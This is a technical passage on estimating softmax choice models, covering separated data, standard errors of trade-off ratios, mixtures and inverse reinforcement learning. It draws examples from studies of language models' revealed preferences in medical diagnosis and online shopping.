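The entropy problem has a solution even when the data are separated. For the operator who never continues, the solution is the limiting distribution (0.4, 0.6, 0). No finite weights produce this distribution, so an algorithm that searches for the weights has no finite optimum to converge to.

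### Algorithms on separated data

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient methods go when the separation is complete. With a small enough fixed step, the weights after t steps are v̂·ln t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly or not at all. The length of w therefore goes to infinity while its direction settles. In the notation used here, the limit v̂ is the max-margin vector, the shortest v for which

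v·(f(s_i,b) − f(s_i,a_i)) ≥ 1

for every choice and every rejected action b. They prove this for two options and, for almost all data sets, for softmax classifiers with more.

If an operator slows down all ten times, the constraints are v₂ − v₁ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that satisfies them is (2, 3). With a step size of 0.03, the weights grow roughly in that direction, from about (12, 18) after ten thousand steps to (22, 32) after a million. Over the same steps, the log-likelihood rises only from about −0.04 to −0.0004, so the fit looks finished even though the weights never stop growing.

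Perfectly consistent slowing down is compatible with this operator valuing a unit of cost at anything between 1 and 2 units of risk. The settled direction gives 1.5, but that value comes from the algorithm, and nothing in the choices favours it. A very small quadratic penalty does not help, because the penalised fit tends to the same max-margin direction as the penalty vanishes, an older result that *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) recalls.

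Newton's method reaches large weights much sooner. Starting from zero, it moves to (6, 9), (8.2, 12.3) and (10.3, 15.4), and it keeps adding about (2, 3) per step. The program eventually meets its stopping rule and reports finite weights whose size depends on the tolerance. If the weights are large and grow when the analyst tightens the tolerance, the data may be separated, and the analyst should run the linear-programming check.

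On separated data, gradient descent can approach the log-likelihood's limit faster with steps larger than the classical size. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) shows that with large constant steps, the fit first jumps up and down, then improves steadily. If the step size is set in proportion to the planned number of steps T, the log-likelihood's final shortfall from its limit is of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/T. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) obtains an exponential rate without the unstable phase by increasing the step size on a fixed schedule.

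In *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, Musat and Boumal (2026) prove that for softmax classifiers the number of steps need not depend on the accuracy wanted, if the step size is large enough for the data and that accuracy. With very large steps, the softmax puts practically all probability on the option with the lowest penalty, and gradient descent becomes the perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s that corrects its weights after each mistake and stops when it makes none. For the operator who always slows down, the log-likelihood falls as low as −2,333 with a step size of 10, but after nine steps the weights are (133, 200) and the fit is perfect to within rounding.

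This speed is of little use to an observer who wants the weights, because the perceptron stops at the first direction that explains every choice. The ratio happens to be 1.5 here too, but in general it need not be the max-margin ratio. The result also does not carry over to overlapping data, where large steps can cause the cycles that Meng and colleagues found. An analyst who does not know whether the data are separated is safer with a line search.

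### Sampling from very large action sets

All these methods slow down in proportion to the number of actions. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), McFadden faced this problem with households that could choose among all the dwellings in a city, so he fit the model to a small sample of alternatives for each household.

For each observed choice, the analyst draws a subset D of the action set by some random rule that may depend on the action taken. Let π(D | b) be the probability of drawing D if the chooser had taken b. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the choice was a, given D, is

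exp(−w·f(s,a) + ln π(D | a)) / Σ_{b in D} exp(−w·f(s,b) + ln π(D | b)).

The sum over the full action set cancels, so the analyst doesn't have to compute it. McFadden requires that D could have been drawn whichever of its actions had been chosen. Under that condition and the usual regularity conditions, maximising the corrected likelihood gives consistent estimates, which approach the true weights as the data grow. The corrections are known numbers added to the penalties, so the log-likelihood is still concave.

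The simplest rule is to keep the chosen action and add a fixed number of others, all equally likely to be picked. Then π(D | b) is the same for every b in D, and the correction cancels. In the driving study, keeping the driver's actual control and 20 of the other 440 would cut the work per sample by a factor of 21. The estimated weights would be less precise, because each choice would be compared with fewer alternatives.

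Other rules need the correction. Suppose an analyst puts braking and slowing down in one group and continuing alone in another, then pairs each chosen action with a random action from the other group. All five decisions to slow down are paired with continuing, but on average only one of the two decisions to continue is paired with slowing down. These pairs give odds of 5 to 1 for slowing down over continuing, but the operator's real odds are 5 to 2. Adding ln π(D | b), which is zero for slowing down and −ln 2 for continuing, restores the real odds.

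The cancellation relies on Luce's axiom, because the odds between two actions must be the same in the sample as in the full set. McFadden states that the method is valid only if the softmax model describes the choices. If the model does not describe them, as with the pony and the two bicycles, the fitted weights can depend on which alternatives the analyst samples, even with unlimited data.

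## Trade-off ratios and their uncertainty, with language models as a case

The operator's fitted weights are 1.43 on risk and 1.94 on cost. Choices determine these weights only relative to the temperature, so neither number means much alone, but the temperature cancels in their ratio. Lowering risk by one unit lowers the penalty by 1.43, and raising cost by 1.43/1.94 = 0.74 units offsets this. The operator therefore acts as if avoiding one unit of risk were worth 0.74 units of cost. When cost is measured in money, economists call this ratio a willingness to pay.

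*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) relies on the same property. The study fine-tunes language models to choose as if their utility were μ − βR, where β is the risk parameter, and estimates β from the logits, the scores a model gives to possible answers before the softmax. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies both fitted coefficients by that constant, so their ratio and the estimate of β stay the same.

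A trade-off ratio has units, here cost per unit of risk, and some analysts change these units by standardising the features before fitting. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) computes willingness to pay from a softmax model of language models' choices, with every feature standardised because the scales differ so much. Each weight is then per standard deviation of its feature, so the analyst has to divide it by that standard deviation before computing a ratio in the original units.

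### Standard errors from the curvature

Another ten choices by the same operator would give somewhat different weights. The standard error of a weight estimates how much it would vary between such samples. Reverdy and Leonard state that, for the softmax model, the estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true weights in large samples, if the model is true and the weights are identified. Their covariance matrix is approximately the inverse of the negative Hessian of the log-likelihood at the fitted weights, so a sharply curved peak gives small standard errors.

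At the operator's fitted probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the variance of risk is 1.09, the variance of cost is 0.49 and their covariance is −0.71. For ten choices, minus the Hessian is

[[10.9, −7.1], [−7.1, 4.9]],

and its inverse is

V = [[1.63, 2.37], [2.37, 3.63]].

The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries, 1.28 for the weight on risk and 1.91 for the weight on cost. Each is almost as large as its weight. Dividing the covariance, 2.37, by the product of the standard errors gives a correlation of 0.97, so if the estimate of one weight is too high, the other almost certainly is too.

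The standard error is 2.28 along the flattest direction, roughly (2, 3), and 0.25 across it. Moving along that direction mainly changes how consistent the operator is, while moving across it changes how the operator trades risk against cost. The ten choices contain much more information about the trade-off than about the consistency.

An analyst can also use the formula to plan an experiment. Because the Hessian does not depend on the choices, a guess at the weights is enough to predict the standard errors before collecting data. Repeating the same situations four times as often halves the standard errors.

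### The delta method

The delta method gives a standard error for a function of the weights by replacing the function with its tangent at the estimates. For the ratio R = w₁/w₂, small errors e₁ and e₂ in the weights change R by about (e₁ − R·e₂)/w₂. The standard error is therefore

SE(R) = √(V₁₁ − 2R·V₁₂ + R²·V₂₂) / |w₂|.

For the operator, the three terms under the root are 1.63, −3.49 and 1.97. They add up to 0.118, so the standard error is 0.344/1.94 = 0.18. Ignoring the covariance would give 0.98 instead. Published tables often give only the standard errors of the weights, which aren't enough to calculate the uncertainty of a ratio.

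Researchers disagree about how reliable this number is. Daly, Hess and deJong argue that such standard errors are exact, although many people regard them as approximations. They reason that a ratio of maximum likelihood estimates is itself the maximum likelihood estimate of the ratio, so its standard error is as valid as those of the weights. Carson (2019) shows that the correctly calculated standard error of willingness to pay is undefined, because the standard error of the cost weight leaves some possibility that the true weight is arbitrarily close to zero.

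The two claims are compatible. If the estimated cost weight follows a normal distribution, some of its values lie so close to zero that the variance of the ratio is infinite, whatever the sample size. A popular shortcut is to draw many weights from the fitted normal distribution and take the standard deviation of their ratios. Daly and colleagues point out that this estimates a variance that does not exist. The delta method instead gives the spread of the normal distribution that the ratio approaches as the data grow, which is a good guide only if the denominator is many standard errors from zero.

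### Why ten choices are too few

The operator's cost weight is only 1.02 standard errors from zero, so under the normal approximation it has a 15% probability of being negative. The usual 95% interval from the delta method runs from 0.39 to 1.08, but it is unreliable here.

As a check, the likelihood gives a 95% interval containing every ratio R for which some weights with w₁ = R·w₂ bring the log-likelihood within 1.92 of its maximum, −10.30. Zero weights satisfy w₁ = R·w₂ for every R, and their log-likelihood is −10.99, only 0.69 below the maximum, so the interval contains every number, positive or negative. Zero weights describe an operator who picks at random and has no trade-off to estimate, and these ten choices are too few to rule that out.

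The estimates are also fragile. If the operator had braked one more time, continued one more time, and slowed down three times instead of five, the fitted weights would be −0.29 and −0.58, which describe someone who seeks out both risk and cost. Their ratio, 0.5, looks ordinary and doesn't show that both weights are negative, so an analyst who publishes a ratio should also publish the signs of the weights.

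With 100 choices in the original proportions, the standard errors fall to 0.40 and 0.60 for the weights and to 0.06 for the ratio. The delta method then gives an interval from 0.63 to 0.85, and the likelihood gives one from 0.64 to 0.93. The two methods now roughly agree at the lower end, but the delta method still understates how large the ratio could be because its interval is always symmetric around the estimate.

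### Simulated choosers and human players

In Reverdy and Leonard's simulation, the estimates were biased upward below about 50 choices, and their spread closely matched the large-sample formula beyond about 100. Their explanation for the bias is that even a noisy chooser usually picks the better option, so a short record tends to look more consistent than the chooser is. A second simulation, with 100 options and true weights of 1, 2 and 3, showed the same upward bias. If the bias multiplies all the weights by about the same factor, most of it cancels from the ratios, but they did not test whether it does.

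Reverdy and Leonard then fitted a softmax model to the choices of 326 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person chose 90 times among 100 squares on a grid and received a noisy number of points for each choice. In the model, people start with a belief about the average payoff, update it after every choice and add some extra value to squares they know little about. The starting beliefs enter the formula nonlinearly, so Reverdy and Leonard replaced it with its linear approximation around a nominal starting belief, which makes the model additive.

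In the approximate model, the first weight is the inverse of the noise level, and the second is that inverse multiplied by the gap between the person's starting belief and the nominal one. Dividing the second weight by the first therefore gives the gap, and adding the nominal value gives the starting belief. The reliability of this estimate varies widely. For the 53 people who did well on one of the two payoff maps, the weights are 0.0393 and −6.86, with standard errors of 0.0012 and 0.23. Their ratio is −175, and adding it to the nominal value of 200 gives a starting belief of about 25 points. For the 153 people who did poorly on the same map, the same calculation gives a starting belief of 15.5 points. But their first weight is 0.360 with a standard error of 90.4, about 250 times the weight itself, so the data barely constrain that belief.

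Among the successful players, the weights differed significantly between the two payoff maps, which suggests that they adapted to the task. The researchers also conclude that these players explored more than the others. That comparison is less secure because, for the two groups, the researchers used different nominal beliefs and fixed different values for how similar people expect neighbouring squares to be.

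### Separating beliefs from weights

So far the observer has known the risk of every action. Under uncertainty, people and AI systems act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ from the observer's. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language models that make medical diagnoses. For each patient, a model can diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. A false positive costs c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN and deferral costs c_defer. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, the expected costs are as follows.

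| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | (1 − p)·c_FP |
| Rule it out | p·c_FN |
| Defer | c_defer |

Once p is fixed, every entry is linear in the three costs. The costs are the weights and the features are (1 − p, 0, 0), (0, p, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the log-likelihood is concave. With only three actions, choices for one patient can identify at most two of the three weights. Choices for two patients with different values of p, both strictly between 0 and 1, are enough to identify all three.

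If the probability of disease, p, is unknown, we can infer much less from the choices. Suppose a language model is equally likely to diagnose a disease or to rule it out for some patient. The two expected costs must then be equal, so c_FN/c_FP = (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.2, a missed case is 4 times as costly as a false alarm. If p is 0.1, it is 9 times as costly. A model that assigns a high cost to missed cases can make the same choices as one that overestimates the probability of disease. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask each language model for the probability in a separate prompt and use the answer as p.

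An alternative is to present choices with stated probabilities, such as lotteries. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves that a sufficiently varied set of lotteries identifies the chooser's utilities even if the chooser's beliefs about other events are unknown. But in Helzner's simulation of 100 choosers, a mixture of 25 choices under uncertainty and 25 choices between lotteries gave intervals for the utilities only 0.8% narrower than 50 choices under uncertainty did. Identification means that enough data would determine the utilities, but an analyst may have far less data than that requires.

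### Fitted costs and stated costs

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Newer models have since appeared, so the results don't describe the current frontier. They fitted the costs by maximum likelihood with L-BFGS-B, interpreted only the ratios between costs, and computed confidence intervals for those ratios by repeating the fit on resampled data.

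They also asked the language models for relative costs, once in general and once for particular patients. Then they counted how often each model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given its stated probability. The table shows the results for the general answers, the costs fitted to ordinary decisions, and the costs fitted to decisions in which the prompt repeated the model's stated probability.

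| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions better than the stated costs for all four models, and Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at reporting their own objectives. The wording of the question weakens this conclusion, because they asked what the relative costs *should* be in a system that supports clinical decisions, and a model could answer that sensibly without describing its own behaviour. The fitted costs also have an advantage because they were chosen to fit these same decisions. Even so, the general stated costs matched more decisions in 3 of the 16 combinations of model and disease. This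 can happen because maximum likelihood maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of matches.

A match rate of 61% or 82% is also hard to judge by itself. An operator who followed the softmax rule exactly, with weights 2 and 3, would take the lowest-penalty action only 58% of the time. So a low rate can come from noisy choices, a wrong model, or both.

A high match rate can also mean little. In some settings the language models deferred almost every time, and the fitted cost of deferral was then close to zero compared with that of a false positive. If a model always defers, the data are separated, and raising both error costs without limit keeps improving the fit. We can infer from such data that the model prefers deferral, but almost nothing about how it weighs false negatives against false positives. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the fitted costs matched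 98.6% of decisions and the stated costs matched none, as would happen with near-constant deferral. The prompt's wording may also matter, because it asks whether the model "can" make a decision and counts a "No" as a deferral, without mentioning any cost.

The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt repeats the probability a model stated. Repeating it made the models more decisive and changed the fitted cost ratios substantially, though it should have changed little if the models already based their decisions on that probability. Either the ordinary decisions did not rest on the stated probabilities, or a number in the prompt changes how a model weighs the costs.

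Yamin and colleagues tested how sensitive the ratios are to errors in the stated probabilities. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios for ordinary decisions by at most 2.5%, and averaging five repeated answers changed them by less than 2%. These checks do not cover systematic errors. If a model acted on probabilities twice as high as those it stated, the fitted cost of a false negative would be twice its true value. For rare diseases the cost of a false positive would hardly change, so the ratio would be wrong by a factor of about two.

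### Predicting the effect of a prompt

Yamin and colleagues also tried to change the models' decisions, in some prompts by specifying the three costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the ratios of the specified costs, but some moved too little, some too far and some in the wrong direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the specified ratios most often, and DeepSeek-R1's ratios were the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

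The researchers tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much a prompt would help. They measured the benefit as the percentage reduction in total cost, using the specified costs and the true outcomes. To predict it, they computed the best decisions under the old fitted costs and under the specified costs, keeping the stated probabilities the same. The predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56. When they replaced the specified costs with costs refitted to the decisions made after the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.91.

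Only the first number measures a prediction, because the second calculation uses the decisions whose effect it is supposed to predict. The 0.91 still indicates that a change in three costs can describe most of the prompt's effect, and that the first prediction was often wrong because the models did not fully adopt the costs they were given.

Another kind of prompt supplied the true probability of the disease. The predicted benefit assumed that the probabilities would improve while the costs stayed the same, and its correlation with the actual benefit was −0.26. Refitting the costs after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.75. The prompt was meant to correct only the probabilities, but it also raised the cost of deferral relative to the cost of errors. Costs fitted under one prompt can therefore predict decisions under another poorly, even when the second prompt adds only a fact.

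### Shopping agents

Price-based ratios are easier to estimate when the analyst controls the features. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop in which a language model sees eight products and buys one. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories. For each of three language models, they fitted a softmax model to almost 4,000 choices, with a separate constant for each product to account for its other qualities.

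Because price enters as a logarithm, the ratio of another weight to the price weight corresponds to a percentage change in price. If a change adds Δ to a product's utility and the coefficient on log price is −b, the seller can multiply the price by exp(Δ/b) without lowering the product's utility below its original level. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 and b is 1.623, so the factor is exp(0.653) = 1.92, a price rise of 92%.

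| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom to top row | +112.6% | +91.2% | +17.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19.4% | +37.4% | +17.2% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8.0% | −14.3% | −11.3% |

The size of a model's weights depends partly on how noisily it chooses, so only the ratios can be compared directly across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the largest price coefficient, 2.190 against about 1.6 for the other two, but this may only be because it chooses less noisily. The price equivalents are ratios, so they do not depend on the noise level, and they show that GPT-4.1 gives up the most money of the three for a better rating.

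Allouah and colleagues give no intervals for these percentages, but rough ones can be calculated from their standard errors, which for Claude are 0.077 for the badge coefficient and 0.079 for the price coefficient. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, the delta method gives a standard error of 0.057 for the ratio of 0.653, and a 95% interval of about 72% to 115% for the price rise. The price coefficient is more than 20 standard errors from zero, so Carson's objection matters little in practice here.

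The larger percentages depend more on the shape of the formula than on the data. The experiment multiplied prices by random factors whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.3. The top row for Claude has a factor of 2.13, which is 2.5 standard deviations from the original price. The calculation assumes that the logarithmic relationship still holds that far out.

The weights are also specific to a model version. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the coefficient on the top row went from −0.07 to 0.59. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove their position preferences. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price, but some of the position preference remained.

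### Consistency as the quantity of interest

A trade-off ratio does not depend on the overall size of the weights, which measures how consistently the chooser picks the better option. Helzner studies this consistency by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. This fixes the scale, so the softmax model can be used to estimate a sensitivity α, the inverse of the temperature. A high α means that choices follow expected utility closely, whatever the chooser believes or values.

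Helzner applied the model to two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two tasks: selecting insurance claims for investigation and choosing between gambles on urns. Each language model made 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures, which control how randomly it picks words. For GPT-4o on the gambles, the estimate of α fell from 110 to 52 as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. On the insurance task, the estimate fell by about 25 per unit of sampling temperature.

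For Claude, the estimates went up and down without a clear trend, but this does not show that sampling temperature has no effect on its choices. Helzner calculates that, on the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner also warns against using α to rank the two models by rationality, because the models wrote their own assessments of the claims and gambles before choosing, and α reflects that whole process, including how the analyst turned the assessments into features.

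## Changes to the model that keep or destroy concavity

The proof of concavity requires penalties that are linear in the unknown weights and a log-sum-exp over the action set. Analysts who want a more realistic model of the chooser usually change one of these. Some changes keep the log-likelihood concave, but others remove the guarantee that every local maximum is global.

### Context effects that stay linear

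Adding interactions between known features, such as fog multiplied by risk, keeps the log-likelihood concave because each interaction is itself a known feature. The weights can also depend on the other actions available. In the linear context logit from *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020), the weight vector in situation s is w + A·m(s), where m(s) is the average feature vector of the action set and A is a matrix of unknown context effects. Each entry of A multiplies one component of f(s,a) and one component of m(s), both of which are known, so the penalty is linear in w and A together and the log-likelihood is jointly concave in them.

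Suppose the operator's weight on cost is 3 and the weight on risk is 1 plus 0.75 times the average risk of the available actions. With all three actions available, the average risk is 4/3 and the weight on risk is 2, so the odds of braking against slowing down are 0.37. If continuing becomes impossible, the average risk falls to 0.5, the weight on risk falls to 1.375 and the odds fall to 0.20. Luce's axiom requires the odds to stay the same, but an analyst can drop the axiom without losing concavity within each action set.

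This change increases the number of unknowns to d² + d for d features. Tomlinson and Benson prove that the data can identify them only if at least d + 1 action sets have average feature vectors in general position. For risk and cost, this means at least three situations whose average feature vectors do not lie on one line. In their data, people offered hotels with higher star ratings tended to pick more expensive ones, and people offered oilier sushi showed more aversion to oiliness. They caution that these patterns are correlations.

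### Noise that is not Gumbel

The softmax formula comes from Gumbel noise, but concavity holds for many other kinds of noise. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood is concave in the utilities if the noise terms are independent, their distributions are fixed in advance, and each has a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave). The utilities −w·f(s,a) are linear in w, so the log-likelihood is also concave in the weights.

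The proof uses a general lemma about probabilities. The chooser takes action a if

w·f(s,b) − w·f(s,a) + ε(a) − ε(b) ≥ 0

for every other action b. The left-hand side is linear in the weights and the noise together. The lemma implies that the probability of satisfying all such inequalities is log-concave in w whenever the joint density of the noise is log-concave. Correlated normal noise meets this condition. An analyst can therefore give two nearly identical bicycles nearly identical noise, which solves the problem with the pony, and still have a concave log-likelihood. The covariances must be fixed beforehand, however, because estimating them adds unknowns that do not enter linearly.

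Azari Soufiani and colleagues also list the Cauchy distribution among their examples, but its density is not log-concave and the result fails for it. With two actions and independent standard Cauchy noise, the log-probability of an action is −1.91 if its penalty is 4 units higher than its rival's, and −3.45 if it is 20 units higher. At the midpoint, 12 units, it is −2.95, which is below the average of those two values, −2.68, so the function is not concave. The Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that, when the penalty is already large, each additional unit lowers the log-probability by less.

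Choice probabilities under normal noise still have no convenient formula, so Azari Soufiani and colleagues used simulation to fit the model. Their normal models fitted election data and sushi rankings better than the Gumbel version did once the sample was large enough.

With two actions, a weaker condition is enough for concavity. Let F(d) be the probability of choosing an action whose penalty is d units lower than the other's. Each observation contributes either ln F(d) or ln(1 − F(d)), and d is linear in the weights, so the log-likelihood is concave if ln F and ln(1 − F) are both concave. This holds when F is the logistic or normal distribution function.

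*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses this fact in a model of AI agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent takes the task action with probability F(θ_T·u_T − θ_C·u_C), where u_T and u_C measure what is at stake for the task and for conduct, and F is the logistic function. The weights θ_T and θ_C minimise the average relative entropy between how often humans reward each action and how often the agent takes it. This average equals minus the expected log-likelihood plus a constant, so it is convex in the weights. The best weights are unique if, in each of two situations whose stakes are not proportional, humans sometimes reward each action. This condition rules out both flat directions and separation.

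Their numerical example has 144 situations, and in 60 of them humans never reward the task. The best overall weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. In one of those 60 situations, where u_T = 3 and u_C = 2, an agent with these weights takes the task action 64% of the time. A formula with two fixed weights cannot represent a strict prohibition.

### Unknowns inside the features

Unknowns inside the features, such as the preview time in the driving model, break concavity, as a jointly fitted temperature does.

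The log-likelihood can even have separate peaks as the preview time varies. One example uses the study's median weights and three samples from a car on the centre line at 20 m/s with zero acceleration. In two samples the driver turns at 0.05 radians per second with the obstacle 24 metres ahead, and in the third at 0.1 radians per second with the obstacle 16 metres ahead. The obstacle term can help explain the gentle turns only when the preview time is close to 1.2 seconds, and the sharper turn only when it is close to 0.8 seconds.

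| Preview time (s) | Log-likelihood of the three samples |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | −12.5 |
| 1.0 | −13.2 |
| 1.2 | −12.7 |
| 1.3 | −13.6 |

A search that starts near 1.2 seconds would stop at the lower peak. Jensen and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights separately for each of their four preview times. The best of the four fits is the global optimum over all weights and those four preview times. This works well for one such unknown, but with three unknowns and ten values for each, the analyst would have to solve a thousand problems, and the optimum could still lie between the grid points.

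### Mixtures of decision-makers

If the data come from several kinds of people, one set of weights may describe none of them well. A mixed logit model instead averages softmax probabilities over different weight vectors. In a discrete version with M types, where type m has share π_m and weights w_m, the probability of a choice is Σ_m π_m·p(a | s, w_m). The log-likelihood contains the logarithm of this sum, so it need not be concave.

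The log-likelihood of a mixture loses concavity because the types are interchangeable. When two types have equal shares, swapping their weight vectors leaves the likelihood unchanged. If the log-likelihood were concave, the midpoint between the two arrangements, where both types have the same weights, would fit at least as well as either. So the log-likelihood cannot be concave when two types fit better than one.

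For example, suppose two operators each face the usual situation ten times. One brakes five times, slows down four times and continues once, and the other brakes once, slows down four times and continues five times. The weights fitted to each operator separately are (1.16, 0.94) and (1.16, 2.55). If the analyst doesn't know which operator is which type, the mixture of these weights has a log-likelihood of −20.25, whichever way the types are labelled. At the midpoint between the two labellings, where both types have weights (1.16, 1.74), the log-likelihood is −21.99.

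The usual method for mixtures is expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from a guess, then repeatedly computes the probability that each observation came from each type and refits the weights, multiplying each observation's log-likelihood by these probabilities. Each refit is a concave problem, and the log-likelihood never falls between rounds, but the process can stop at a local maximum. Tomlinson and Benson used EM for a mixture version of their context model, and it did better than stochastic gradient descent on 18 of 22 datasets. It is sensible to compare runs from several starting points, although agreement between them does not prove that the maximum is global.

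In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to whole routes through a small grid. They mixed ten routes from a simulated traveller who liked grass with ten from one who liked rocks, removed the labels, and used EM to recover both sets of weights and the squares that neither traveller could enter. The method found the forbidden squares but also marked some permitted squares as forbidden because neither traveller had visited them.

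### Reward models with learned features

Developers of language models often train a reward model on human comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to a prompt. The standard model of these choices is the softmax rule with two actions. As Zeng and colleagues explain, it gives the preferred response a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ is that response's reward and r₂ is the other's.

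If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as length or the number of factual errors, the log-likelihood is concave. It is also concave if the analyst fits only the last linear layer of a trained neural network and freezes the rest. Developers usually train the earlier layers too, so the features also depend on unknown parameters.

The simplest such network multiplies one input x by two unknown numbers, so r = u·v·x. Suppose people compare ten pairs of responses that differ by one unit of x and prefer the higher one eight times. The log-likelihood depends only on the product u·v and reaches its maximum of −5.00 when the product is 1.39, which happens at both u = v = 1.18 and u = v = −1.18. It is not concave, because it falls to −6.93 halfway between these points, at u = v = 0. The gradient there is also zero, so a gradient search that starts at that point never moves. The log-likelihood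 would be concave if the product were treated as a single weight.

Every local maximum of this small network's log-likelihood has the same value, so all of them are global. Losing concavity removes the guarantee that local maxima are global, but does not by itself make the search fail. For larger networks the practical consequences are less clear. Zeng and colleagues note that the loss cannot be minimised exactly when a language model learns directly from demonstrations with a non-convex class of policies, and they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

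Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model. It expresses the reward through the logarithm of the language model's probability for a response divided by a reference model's. The comparison formula stays the same, but the unknowns are now all the language model's parameters, so the log-likelihood is not concave in them.

### Sequences of actions with certain outcomes

So far, we have treated each choice separately. But a driver who plans ahead may accept a penalty now to avoid a larger one later. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards or penalties from the sequences of actions such a planner takes. It usually models the decisions as a Markov decision process, in which each action produces a penalty and leads to a new state, possibly at random.

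Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. Shah and colleagues give its formula for a complete path. Written in terms of penalties, the probability of path ξ is proportional to exp(−w·F(ξ)), where F(ξ) is the sum of the feature vectors along the path. If every action has only one possible outcome and the starting state is known, choosing a sequence of actions amounts to choosing a path from one large action set. This set is finite when the number of steps is finite, so the concavity argument still applies, and the gradient is still the difference between expected and observed feature totals.

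The number of paths grows quickly. Ten successive choices among three actions give 59,049 paths. A backward recursion makes it unnecessary to list them. Let V_t(s) be the soft value of state s at step t, defined by

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(−w·f(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s′)),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to and the value after the last step is zero. V_t(s) equals the log-sum-exp of minus the total penalties of all paths that start from s. The probability of action a at step t is

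exp(−w·f(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s′) − V_t(s)).

In the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities along a path, each V_{t+1} appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The sum is then −w·F(ξ) − V₀(s₀), a linear function of w minus a convex one, and therefore concave in w. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the same path formula from the recursion.

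Many models multiply future values by a known discount factor γ below 1. The soft values then don't fully cancel, but each one that remains has the negative coefficient γ − 1, so the log-likelihood is still concave. But if the record stops before the last step, the soft value of the final observed state remains with a positive coefficient, and the sum may no longer be concave.

The cancellation also requires planning and choosing to use the same smooth maximum. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a chooser who plans as if every later action will be the best one, but picks each action by the softmax rule. The ordinary maximum and log-sum-exp do not cancel, so concavity is not guaranteed even when outcomes are certain. The maximum also creates kinks where the gradient does not exist. Maximum likelihood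 still gave the best results of the methods they compared on two test problems, a grid world and a sailing simulator.

### Uncertain outcomes

When outcomes are random, the chooser can only use the expected soft value of the next state, and the recursion becomes

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(−w·f(s,a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s,a]).

The soft value of every state is still convex in the weights, which we can prove by working backwards from the last step. At the last step, the soft value is the log-sum-exp of linear functions, which is convex. At any earlier step, the expected value is an average of convex functions, so it is convex and stays convex when we add a linear penalty. Log-sum-exp is convex and increasing in each argument, so applying it to these convex functions gives another convex function.

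The trouble comes from the observed outcomes. For one complete record with feature total F, the log-probability of the actions is

−w·F − V₀(s₀) + Σ_t ( E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s_t,a_t] − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) ).

Each term in the sum is the difference between the soft value the chooser could expect and the soft value of the state that followed. If the observer knows the true outcome probabilities, these differences average to zero over all possible records, so the expected log-likelihood is concave. In a finite sample the differences rarely cancel, and each is a difference of two convex functions, which can curve upward or downward.

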